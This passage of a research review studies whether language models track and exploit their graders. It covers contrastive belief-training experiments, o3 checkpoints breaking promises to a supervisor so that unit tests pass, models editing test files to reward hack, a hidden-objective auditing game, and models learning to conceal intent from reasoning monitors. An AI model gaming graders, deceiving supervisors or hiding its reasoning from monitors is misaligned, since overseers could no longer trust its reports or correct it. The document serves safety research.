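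4. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each world.
5. Give both copies the same coding tasks and count how often they use comprehensions.

The documents describe what each authority wants and never how AI models respond, since a model could simply imitate such a response. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, gives the resulting measure a name:

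grader gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f).

Here f is the behavior, R is how often a copy shows it, G is the grader and D is the other authority. If 90% of one copy's solutions use comprehensions and 30% of the other's do, the gap is 60 points in the grader's favor. A negative gap means the model follows the other authority.

A rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move, so the researchers mostly compared log odds, ln[R/(1 − R)], instead of the rates (R) themselves. On that scale, a rise from 50% to 60% counts about as much as a rise from 90% to 93%.

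The setup includes a second authority because a single belief proved ambiguous. A model that learns that graders reward comprehensions might infer that users like them too, and use them to help the user. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership made this kind of inference. After reading that EU law favored comprehensions, it reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law and started using comprehensions.

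Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but capable models treat such statements with suspicion. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 concluded that a stated conflict between the grader's and the user's preferences was a test, and wrote the code in the user's preferred style. That choice could reflect loyalty to the user or an attempt to please whoever was running the test.

### Code style and broken promises

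Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training. They used three harmless choices of coding style and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU regulation. Every combination needed its own pair of copies, which came to 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint.

Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favor grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever authority the grader was compared with. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. If the later checkpoints had just become better at absorbing documents or more obedient in general, those gaps should have grown too. The increase in the grader's favor was clear on short Python tasks but weaker and less certain on two of the other main tests, and the researchers don't know why.

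They then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but it can't finish the task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
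| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to about 4.2. The same pattern appeared in the log falsification test.

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents. Documents describing a grader that rewards finished tasks therefore changed the rate little, while documents describing the opposite nearly eliminated broken promises. One explanation is that the model already assumed that finishing the task mattered most. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate substantially. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest in general.

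In one transcript, the late checkpoint writes that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then writes that the grader runs unit tests, which will fail if it keeps its promise, and it breaks the promise. The researchers chose this transcript because it was striking, so it doesn't show what is typical. But the rates in the table are hard to explain unless the model distinguishes what the grader rewards from what the leadership wants.

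This is close to the distinct representation in the strongest claim about evaluator modeling, but the model had to distinguish what one party wants from what the other wants, whereas a model that exploits the hurried rater has to distinguish her verdict from the truth.

### Testing the measurement

To check that their method didn't find reward-seeking in every model, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since this version had learned its role least well and the original model already favored the grader.

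Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, provided a harder check with two models it had trained to reward hack. Both had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the test files. For comprehensions, the average grader gap was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version trained to reward hack. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. This fits Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned to reward hack more strongly.

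The synthetic documents never mention editing tests. A narrow habit of editing tests would not explain why these models also adopted the kind of loop the grader supposedly prefers, which suggests that they had learned something more general about satisfying graders.

One reader objected that a company's leadership is unlikely to hold strict views on quotation marks, so a model might find this less believable than the claim that a grader checks style. Højmark and colleagues accept that documents about one authority may be more believable than those about another, which could bias the gap measured at any one checkpoint. But they used the same documents for every checkpoint, so this can't explain why the gap grows over training.

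The same reader pointed out that the experiments include no analysis of the model's internals. They show that the model's behavior depends on a belief about the grader, but not how it represents that belief or whether it predicts particular verdicts.

A gap near zero on a new model is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that the model doesn't seek reward or that the beliefs didn't take hold. The researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and even then models sometimes failed to recall the new beliefs during a task. The evidence for growth over training comes from a single run without safety training, and mostly from short programming tasks. When a reader asked whether the method would last, one of the researchers expected that fake documents might stop working on more capable models.

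### Grader awareness in activations

Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic looked for grader awareness in Claude Opus 4.8 with a monitor that reads the model's internal activations. According to the model's system card, the monitor found signs of this awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, examines whether the model thinks about its grader without saying so (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into written descriptions, and compared the results with those from linear probes. This unspoken grader awareness was common in some coding environments, especially those where the grader was easy to exploit. It usually looked like a passive belief that someone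 would grade the work, but in some cases the model seemed to act deliberately to satisfy the grader it imagined.

The researchers also tested whether this awareness affected the model's behavior. They derived three directions in activation space from contrasting prompts and used them to push the model's activations away from grader awareness. Habits that graders seemed to encourage became less common, and the model earned less reward in training. However, these habits mainly concerned style and presentation, and suppressing the awareness did not produce any serious misbehavior.

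Grader awareness was also weaker in deployment than in the relevant training environments. When the researchers made training environments look more like deployment, some of the same coding habits changed considerably, but grader awareness fell only modestly or not at all. So other factors must contribute to those habits, and some of the habits may be reflexes of the kind the critic described.

Anthropic also tried sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, but found no usable feature for grader awareness. The researchers suspect that the concept is too complex for the features they had, or that their way of interpreting features was inadequate.

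These results meet the requirements for a decodable and causal representation, but mostly of the fact that a grader exists. A model can represent that fact without representing what the grader will approve. Højmark and colleagues report a finding that comes closer to a representation of the grader's blind spots. Probes on Fable 5 showed that the model represents more and less exploitable environments differently, and this difference grew over training. But the difference is between whole environments, and it doesn't amount to a prediction that a particular wrong answer will pass.

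Recognizing a test is a separate ability. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behavior so far.

### Why stated reasoning can mislead

Models sometimes take actions aimed at a grader without mentioning it in their reasoning. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. At least 7% of the transcripts must therefore contain such an action without any written reasoning about the grader.

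Training can widen this difference. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Bowen Baker and colleagues that a monitor reading a model's reasoning catches far more reward hacking in coding tasks than one given only its actions. But models trained against such a monitor learned to hide their intent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training against metagaming in the written reasoning could make a model better at avoiding detection.

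The same doubt applies to o3's log falsification results, where metagaming almost disappeared from the released model's reasoning. Training against a monitor is only one way a model might come to leave such thoughts out.

Stated reasoning can also overstate the grader's role. Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model, on prompts in which the user claims to be one of its graders, says he gives low scores to hedging and partial answers, and asks the model to keep the conversation secret. When the claim was present, the actual training reward matched this description and favored full answers to harmful requests. When the claim was absent, the reward penalized those answers.

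Before training, the model gave no harmful answers to the test requests, with or without the claim. After 150 steps, it gave harmful answers to 96% of the requests with the claim and under 1% without it. In 94% of the harmful cases, the model's reasoning cited the grader's preference for full answers as a reason to comply, and in 22% it noted that the conversation might be a test.

A paraphrase without the original trigger words also triggered harmful answers, so the model had learned more than a fixed string of words. Openers in which the user denied being a grader had less effect, as we would expect if the model responded to their meaning. But this was a single training run, and the researchers chose the claim to be a grader as an arbitrary trigger for harmful answers, not as a test of what the model believes about graders.

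Another experiment in the same paper gives a reason to doubt the stated motive. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded harmful answers to requests rewritten as math problems, training both the original model and versions that had first learned written rules, including one against causing harm. By the end, 92% of the original model's answers were harmful, compared with 85% to 91% for the others. The rule-trained models argued that their rules didn't apply before 92% of their harmful answers, while the original model did so before only 34%. The stated reasons differed much more than the behavior did, so the model that cited its grader may also have been justifying an answer that training had already made likely.

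### What each kind of training reveals and rewards

No study has trained matched models, some with feedback labels and others with reinforcement learning, and compared what they learned about the same grader. What follows is an inference from how the two methods work.

Feedback labels reveal more about the grader than reinforcement learning does. A label-conditioned model sees which texts were approved and which were rejected, including texts it would never have written itself. In reinforcement learning, the model's weights change only in response to its own attempts, so if it never invents a source, it can't learn from training that a hurried rater would approve an invented one.

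Reinforcement learning trains a model more strongly than label conditioning does to use what it has learned about the rater. When the model can't find the right answer, a confident tone raises the chance of the rater's approval from 10% to 60%, a large gain in reward. For a label-conditioned model, learning how the rater responds to tone barely lowers the loss. But a habit of sounding confident would earn the same reward as a detailed model of the rater, so training with a single rater whose tastes are fixed may teach only the habit.

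When graders differ, a model can get more approval by telling them apart. Suppose the hurried rater never approves "I don't know", while a stricter grader always approves it and never approves a wrong guess. Each grades half of the questions the model can't answer. A model that always bluffs gets 30% approval, and one that always admits ignorance gets 50%. A model that can tell from the task who is grading, and responds accordingly, gets 80%. Large training runs use many environments with different graders, which may be why Højmark and colleagues expect tracking the grader to be a useful general strategy.

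This incentive is weaker when graders are accurate or hard to predict. One reader of the debate about o3 suggested that much of the ordinary helpfulness of coding agents also comes from reinforcement learning, with complicated grading criteria and realistic prompts. A model that can't guess what such a grader will check may earn the most reward by doing the work well.

In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model has a draft but no verdict, so it helps to predict whether the draft will pass. Transcripts from o3 contain many attempts at this forward prediction, which masked labels never require.

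Neither method has to teach a model what a grader is. Pretraining data includes a lot of text about exams, code tests and the training of language models, and the synthetic documents changed beliefs about graders without showing the model any verdicts. The early and late o3 checkpoints were trained on the same documents, but the documents affected the late one's behavior far more. Reinforcement learning seems to have made such beliefs influence behavior more, whether or not it also added to their content.

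Labels, by contrast, might teach a model a great deal about an evaluator's standards without leading it to apply them until a user asks for approved text. If so, a model trained on labels and then by reinforcement learning with the same evaluator could be more likely to exploit that evaluator's mistakes than a model trained by either method alone. Researchers could test this by adapting the contrastive method to label-trained models.

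## How to test a label-trained model for a representation of its evaluator

If a test finds no representation of the evaluator in a label-trained model, either the model lacks one or the test missed it. Researchers can better judge which by first running the test on a model they have deliberately taught about its evaluator. The closest existing example is an auditing game Anthropic ran in 2025, in which one group trained a flaw into a model and other groups tried to find it.

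### A model taught about reward models' mistakes

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make. In this fiction, reward models like chocolate in any recipe and mark down health advice that recommends seeing a doctor. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, in two stages:

1. Train it on synthetic documents, such as paper abstracts and company memos, that describe all 52 mistakes.
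2. Train it to exploit 47 of them, using example answers and then reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that really made those 47 mistakes.

After reading the documents, the model exploited the mistakes about as often as the original Haiku did. The second stage made it exploit the 47 much more often. It also began to exploit the other five, though these had never earned it any reward. One of the five was a supposed liking for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. When the researchers skipped the documents and kept the second stage, the model exploited those five much less. So it was using what it had read about reward models, in addition to any separate habits it had learned for the 47.

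Another test used the prompt to introduce new reward-model mistakes. The model read several news articles, one of which reported that reward models like a particular feature, such as unnecessary code blocks, and then answered a question about a different article. For comparison, the researchers attributed such preferences to four other groups, including mathematicians. Before the second stage, the model was about as likely to satisfy the other groups' preferences as those of reward models, but it increasingly favored reward models during that stage.

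The strongest claim about evaluator modeling is that the model has a distinct representation of its evaluator that drives its behavior. These results come close to supporting that claim because the documents present the preferences as mistakes. But the researchers gave the model this information in words, whereas a label-trained model would have to infer it from verdicts.

Marks and colleagues also trained the model to hide its objective, then gave it to four teams who knew nothing about its training:

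| Team | Access | What led the team to the objective | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | A sparse autoencoder feature | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Prefilled answers and sparse autoencoders | 31 |
| 3 | The same, but no sparse autoencoders | Prefilled answers and keyword searches | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation only | Did not find it | Over 70 |

An auditor can prefill a model's answer by writing the first words and letting the model continue. When one opening was written as if the model were privately planning what not to mention, the model mentioned RLHF or reward models in 11% of samples. Team 3 was about to search the training data for such terms when it found the documents by luck, through a made-up name that recurred in the data.

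Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features became active. One was a feature that responds to text about reward models' mistakes. The researchers later found that an ordinary text search with the same sentence would have returned one of the synthetic documents in 20th place, so this result is weak evidence that the features uncovered hidden knowledge. In other cases, the features revealed more than the search. Two features for reward models' mistakes were active on more than 90% of the tokens that open the assistant's turn, even when users asked about unrelated things.

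All three successful teams solved the game by finding the synthetic documents. A label-trained model has no such documents in its training data, so the same methods may work less well on it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence for this. Its 56 models were trained to have hidden behaviors, some on documents that described the behavior and others on conversations that demonstrated it. Among models given the milder of two kinds of secrecy training, interpretability tools raised an automated auditor's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained models but left it at about 34% on the conversation-trained ones.

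### The replication and a null result

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, using direct preference optimization for the second stage. This method makes a preferred answer more probable relative to a rejected one. The new model also exploited mistakes that its training had never rewarded. When they instead trained it only to imitate high-scoring answers, it exploited those mistakes less than it had after being trained on the documents.

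This fits the idea that a model learns more about its evaluator if it sees rejected text as well as approved text. However, the researchers tried to remove every example where one of the held-out mistakes could have applied, and they think they probably missed some where it could have applied but didn't. A model that imitates those examples would learn not to exploit the mistake.

Two auditing methods from the original game essentially failed on the Llama version once the model had learned to keep its secret. In the original game, having the model write the user's side of a conversation revealed something about reward models' mistakes in 1.2% of samples, and having it complete a text about "the assistant" did so in 11.4%. A sparse autoencoder feature was active both when the Llama version exploited a mistake and when it processed the synthetic documents, but in the original Llama the same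 feature responds to chemistry terms and other technical text.

The Llama version also showed little sign of treating reward models specially. On the test with news articles, it satisfied reward models only slightly more often than other groups, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. In Haiku, that difference grew by 11 percentage points over training.

An independent researcher's online follow-up found almost no difference between evaluators. Each prompt stated a preference, such as a liking for bullet points, and attributed it to reward models, peer reviewers or ordinary readers. Over 2,250 answers, the Llama version matched the stated preference 80.0%, 80.0% and 78.4% of the time, respectively. The scoring was crude. For example, it counted any answer with more than three line breaks as using bullet points. The prompts all stated a preference, so some of the matches probably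 reflect how the model writes anyway. A stated preference also works much like an instruction, which a model might follow whoever it came from.

The Llama version is therefore a doubtful benchmark for testing whether a model represents one particular evaluator. Other models can fail as benchmarks simply because they don't clearly show the behavior planted in them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 models from AuditBench, and only seven met criteria, set in advance, for clearly showing their planted behavior.

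### Reading verdicts from likelihood ratios

The weakest claim is that a model's probabilities imply the evaluator's verdicts. To test it, researchers can take new answers and check whether the ratio of each answer's probability after "good" to its probability after "bad" predicts the evaluator's verdict. They should report results for the blind spot separately, since a model can do well overall by recognizing correct answers.

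A sharper test uses edited pairs, such as a confident and a plain version of the same wrong answer. Both versions answer the same question, so the prior odds of approval cancel out when researchers compare the two ratios. For the hurried rater, a confident tone multiplies the odds of approval by 13.5 if the answer is wrong (approval rises from 10% to 60%) and by 4.75 if it is right (from 80% to 95%). If a model had learned only that she likes confidence, the model's odds would rise by a factor of about 3.9 in both cases.

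Small errors can build up over a long answer and cause a false failure, so the two versions should differ in as few words as possible. Researchers should also test paraphrases, in case the ratio depends on specific words. Passing the test shows only that the model has an implicit evaluator.

### Probing for the verdict and the truth

The next claim is that the verdict can be decoded from activations. The hurried rater's verdict matches the truth for 78.5% of answers, so a probe that detects only correctness could be mistaken for a fairly good probe of approval.

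*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows that even perfect accuracy doesn't establish what a probe measures. Suppose one probe gives approved answers a score of 1 and rejected answers a score of 0, and a second probe does the same but adds half a point whenever the answer is correct. Both score every approved answer above every rejected one, so both separate the two groups perfectly. But if an edit changes whether an answer is correct without changing the verdict, only the second probe's score changes.

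Klein found large differences of this kind. In one experiment, Klein trained probes to detect whether restaurant reviews praised the service, using data in which good service and good food usually went together. Nine probes on Qwen2.5-7B were about equally accurate, but edits that changed only the opinion of the food moved their "service" scores by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. When the training data had no correlation between service and food, the same edits moved the most accurate probes' scores by only 2% to 28% of that gap.

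Researchers can apply the same remedy to evaluators by training probes on equal numbers of approved correct, approved wrong, rejected correct and rejected wrong answers. They can then edit new answers to change the evaluator's verdict but not the answers' correctness, and vice versa.

A test that uses only the answers on which verdict and truth disagree can't distinguish a probe for approval from a probe for wrongness. Every approved answer in that group is wrong and every rejected one is right, so a probe that detects only wrongness would score perfectly as a probe for approval. Klein therefore treats such cases as a stress test. They were still useful for choosing among probes, and the probe chosen this way was usually less sensitive to the unwanted attribute.

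A probe also needs controls for what it could learn by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word in a vocabulary a random part of speech and trained probes to predict it. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high accuracy on the real parts of speech showed little about the language model.

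The equivalent control for verdicts is to give each question a random verdict and split its answers between the training and test sets. If every answer had its own random verdict, no probe could beat chance on new answers, so the control could not measure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially in a randomly initialized network. Such accuracy therefore also depends on the network, which makes an untrained network a useful further comparison. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends also comparing the probe with the best classifier that researchers can build from surface features, which here would include tone and length.

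The most important controls are the base model and a model trained on the same text without labels. Even with these controls, a probe could predict the hurried rater's verdict by combining separate signals for correctness and tone that the model itself never combines. The best way to address this is to train a second model on the same text with another evaluator's verdicts. It should contain the same signals, so if a probe for the hurried rater works better in the model trained on her labels, those labels must have added something the probe can use.

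If separate probes for the verdict and the truth pass all these checks, the model represents the two separately. The strongest claim also requires the model to use that difference.

### Changing the decoded representation

Researchers can test the third claim, that the representation causes behavior, by altering the representation. For example, they can push activations toward "approved" when the prompt contains no label. If the model then writes more of what the evaluator approves, including errors the evaluator misses, the direction affects the model's writing. With the hurried rater, a direction for a confident tone would have much the same effect, so researchers should also push along a tone direction and compare the results.

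Strengthening a feature can change a model's behavior in a confusing direction. When Marks and colleagues strengthened a feature for reward models' mistakes, the model sometimes became much less likely to exploit those mistakes, and they don't yet know why.

Another approach is to delete the information and see whether the "good" label still works. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that the usual method, removing the direction a probe reads, doesn't delete the information. If a network stores the verdict in two places, erasing the one the probe reads disables that probe, but a new probe can read the other. In small networks trained on formal tasks such as tracking nested brackets, a new probe trained after the removal nearly always matched the first probe's original accuracy.

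The alternative is to keep training probes and removing their directions until no linear probe beats chance. In two pretrained models that Jiang fine-tuned on these tasks, this reduced relative accuracy by 71% and 89%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%. The models may still encode the information nonlinearly.

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* shows how to control a deletion experiment with random neurons and a second task. Disabling the 1% of neurons in a layer that best predicted success cut accuracy on competition math from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over four layers, while disabling random neurons left it at 74.6%. In a separate check on one layer, disabling the success-predicting neurons hardly worsened answers to factual questions. The authors call this evidence preliminary. The neurons track whether an answer will be correct,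 so the result doesn't show that a model represents an evaluator's errors.

An intervention can also change behavior by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, as earlier work cited by Jiang demonstrated. Checking that ordinary changes in the label move activations along the direction used in the intervention helps rule this out.

### New subjects and different evaluators

To test whether a model uses a distinct representation of its evaluator, researchers need situations where habit and knowledge of the evaluator would lead to different behavior. One option is to train the model on labels that reveal an evaluator's blind spot in one subject, then test the model in another. Suppose the labels on history answers show that the hurried rater misses invented sources, and none of the labeled medical answers contain any. Researchers could then prompt the model for medical answers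 using the approval label and count the invented sources.

If the model invents sources, it may only have linked the "good" label to citations in general. To test this, the researchers could train two models on the same history labels but different medical ones. In the first model's medical labels, the rater approves many confident errors, and in the second's she catches them. The first model should invent more sources than the second if the models infer how carefully she reads medical answers, but both should invent them equally often if they have only linked "good" to citations.

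Researchers can also train a model with labels that name two raters, then change only the name in the prompt and check whether the model's errors shift to the kind the newly named rater misses. A shift would show that behavior depends on the evaluator, although the model could have learned separate habits for each name. Describing an unfamiliar rater in the prompt is a harder test, but the follow-up on the Llama version shows its weakness. If the description states what the rater likes, a model can comply without considering who will judge the answer. It would be better to describe how the rater works, such as how long she spends on each answer, and leave the model to infer which errors she will miss.

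### Asking the model to describe its rater

Models can sometimes describe a pattern they have seen only in scattered examples. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on distances between known cities and an unidentified "City 50337". Afterward, the models could often identify it as Paris, although no training document did. Other models learned the odds of a biased coin from individual tosses, or wrote the definition of a function after seeing only its inputs and outputs.

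Models can also describe their own habits. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work by Betley and colleagues (2025) in which a model trained on insecure code could state, "The code I write is insecure."

Developers could similarly ask a label-trained model which mistakes its rater tends to miss. A specific, correct answer is good evidence that the model represents the rater's verdict as distinct from the truth. The model could still guess correctly, because many raters overlook errors that are stated confidently. Treutlein and colleagues controlled for guessing by asking the same question about other names from training and checking how often the model gave the target answer. A correct guess is also less likely if the rater's blind spot is one that no one would expect.

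A wrong answer is much harder to interpret. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) ran an experiment very similar to learning about a rater. They trained models to choose between products on behalf of 100 fictional characters, each with hidden preferences about five features, such as a washing machine's noise and price. The training data contained only the choices. The researchers then asked the models to state each character's preferences as numbers.

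At an early checkpoint of a 32-billion-parameter model, the preferences implied by its choices correlated at 0.82 with the characters' true preferences, but the preferences it reported correlated at only 0.25 with those implied by its choices. Three times as far into training, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller models from the same family learned to make the choices but never to report the preferences accurately, and two of them reported them noticeably worse than chance. So a small label-trained model might predict its rater well and still be unable to describe her.

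Atkinson and colleagues also looked for a way to tell whether a model's report comes from the same internal process as its choices. They estimated how much each part of the trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two sets of estimates. The average similarity was 0.34 in models with accurate reports and 0.08 in models with inaccurate ones. Researchers could make the same comparison between a label-trained model's description of its rater and its response to the "good" label.

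Training can help models describe their own behavior, but the descriptions may leave out the evaluator. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used hundreds of models with known behaviors to train a small set of additional weights meant to make a model report its own behaviors. The Llama version of the auditing model reported 16 of its 52 behaviors with the new weights and two without them. It never stated that it was trying to get high scores from reward models. A label-trained model might likewise report that it sounds confident without mentioning that its rater misses confident errors.

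Accurate descriptions can also have a simple cause. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding a single direction to a model's activations largely reproduced its self-aware behavior. The effect was specific to each task, so a model that can describe how its rater judges history answers may not be able to describe how its rater judges medical answers.

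### Changing what the model believes about its rater

The contrastive method of Højmark and colleagues tests whether a model acts on its beliefs about a grader. To adapt it to a label-trained model, researchers could train one copy on documents reporting that the hurried rater now checks every source, and another on documents reporting that she has stopped checking them. If the model uses a representation of what she fails to check, the second copy should invent more sources than the first when asked for approved answers.

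The labels should include the rater's name so that the model can connect them with the rater in the documents, since a bare "good" token doesn't identify anyone. Even then, finding no effect would be weak evidence that the model doesn't represent her. Haiku was trained on documents about reward models' mistakes but didn't exploit those mistakes until further training rewarded it for doing so, and a label-trained model might also learn the new facts without acting on them. A positive result would need to be compared with a model trained on the same text without labels, because documents about careful checking might make any model more honest.

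### A proposed experiment

The following design combines these tests. It is a proposal, and no one has run it.

The evaluator would be a program that checks factual answers against an answer key but is designed to approve wrong answers that cite a source as often as correct ones. It would approve 95% of both, and 5% of other wrong answers. A second evaluator would be identical, except that it would approve wrong answers containing an analogy at the higher rate, instead of those citing a source. Pretraining probably teaches models that people trust sources more than analogies, so comparing results from the two evaluators would also show how much the models relied on that prior knowledge.

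The researchers would sample answers from one base model and edit them so that half cite a source and half contain an analogy, regardless of whether they are correct. Medical answers would contain neither, which leaves medicine free for testing whether the blind spot transfers. They would then train six kinds of model:

| Training | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|
| The answers without labels | The effect of the text |
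| Labels before the text, masked from the loss | The effect of conditioning on verdicts |
| Labels after the text, predicted | The effect of having to judge |
| Shuffled labels before the text | The effect of labels that carry no information |
| Approved answers only | The effect of selection without rejected text |
| Reinforcement learning from the same evaluator | The effect of rewarding exploitation |

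The first four models would use the same answers. The fifth would repeat its smaller set until it had trained as much as the others, and the last would generate its own answers and receive the same number of verdicts. Both evaluators could share the unlabeled and shuffled models, so each run would need ten models. Given the results of Atkinson and colleagues, at least one run should use a model with about 30 billion parameters.

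The first check would be whether the model with labels before the text had learned the blind spot. On questions that the base model gets right 90% of the time, citing a source hardly affects approval, so an ideal model asked for approved answers would cite a source in 52% of them. On questions that the base model gets right 10% of the time, it would cite a source in 87% of its answers. A model that had learned only that approved answers tend to cite sources would cite them about 66% of the time on both kinds of question, if the two were equally common.

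Passing this check would not show how the model does it. The other tests would compare three possibilities, here for the evaluator that falls for sources:

| Test | Many separate associations | One blended sense of approval | Separate verdict and truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for this evaluator's verdict | No better than in a model trained on the other evaluator's labels | Better | Better |
| Push activations toward approval, without a label | Little consistent effect | More sources, and the model rates wrong answers with sources as more likely to be true | More sources, with no change in its ratings of truth |
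| Add documents saying that the evaluator now checks answers with sources | No change | Little change | Fewer sources in answers meant to be approved |
| Ask which mistakes the evaluator misses | No useful answer | Describes answers with sources as good | Identifies wrong answers with sources |

Real models may fall between these columns, and the last row is informative only if the model gives an answer. Comparing kinds of training would matter as much as any single result. If the unlabeled model passed the same probes, the representation would likely come from pretraining or the text. If only the model that predicts labels after the text passed them, conditioning alone would probably not be enough to create the representation. If the documents affected the reinforcement learning model most, that would support the idea that reward teaches models to act on what they believe about a grader.

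A rule-based evaluator is unusually simple, so a second version should use a learned reward model. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) describes a way to find such a model's blind spots. A language model suggests features that might raise the reward model's score, and other language models rewrite answers to add or remove each feature. A feature counts as a bias if it raises the score but a stronger judge prefers the version without it. On questions about events that never happened, invented details raised the score of Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, by an average of 2.52 points, although the judge preferred the answers with those details only 15.6% of the time. On some topics, the reward model also gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words, a bias that a language model is unlikely to guess.

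Testing one additional model would make negative results easier to interpret. Before training on labels, this model would be trained on documents that describe the evaluator's blind spot, as Haiku was in the auditing game, and then trained with reinforcement learning to exploit part of that blind spot. If the tests found nothing in this model either, their negative results on the other models would be only weak evidence that those models don't represent their evaluator.
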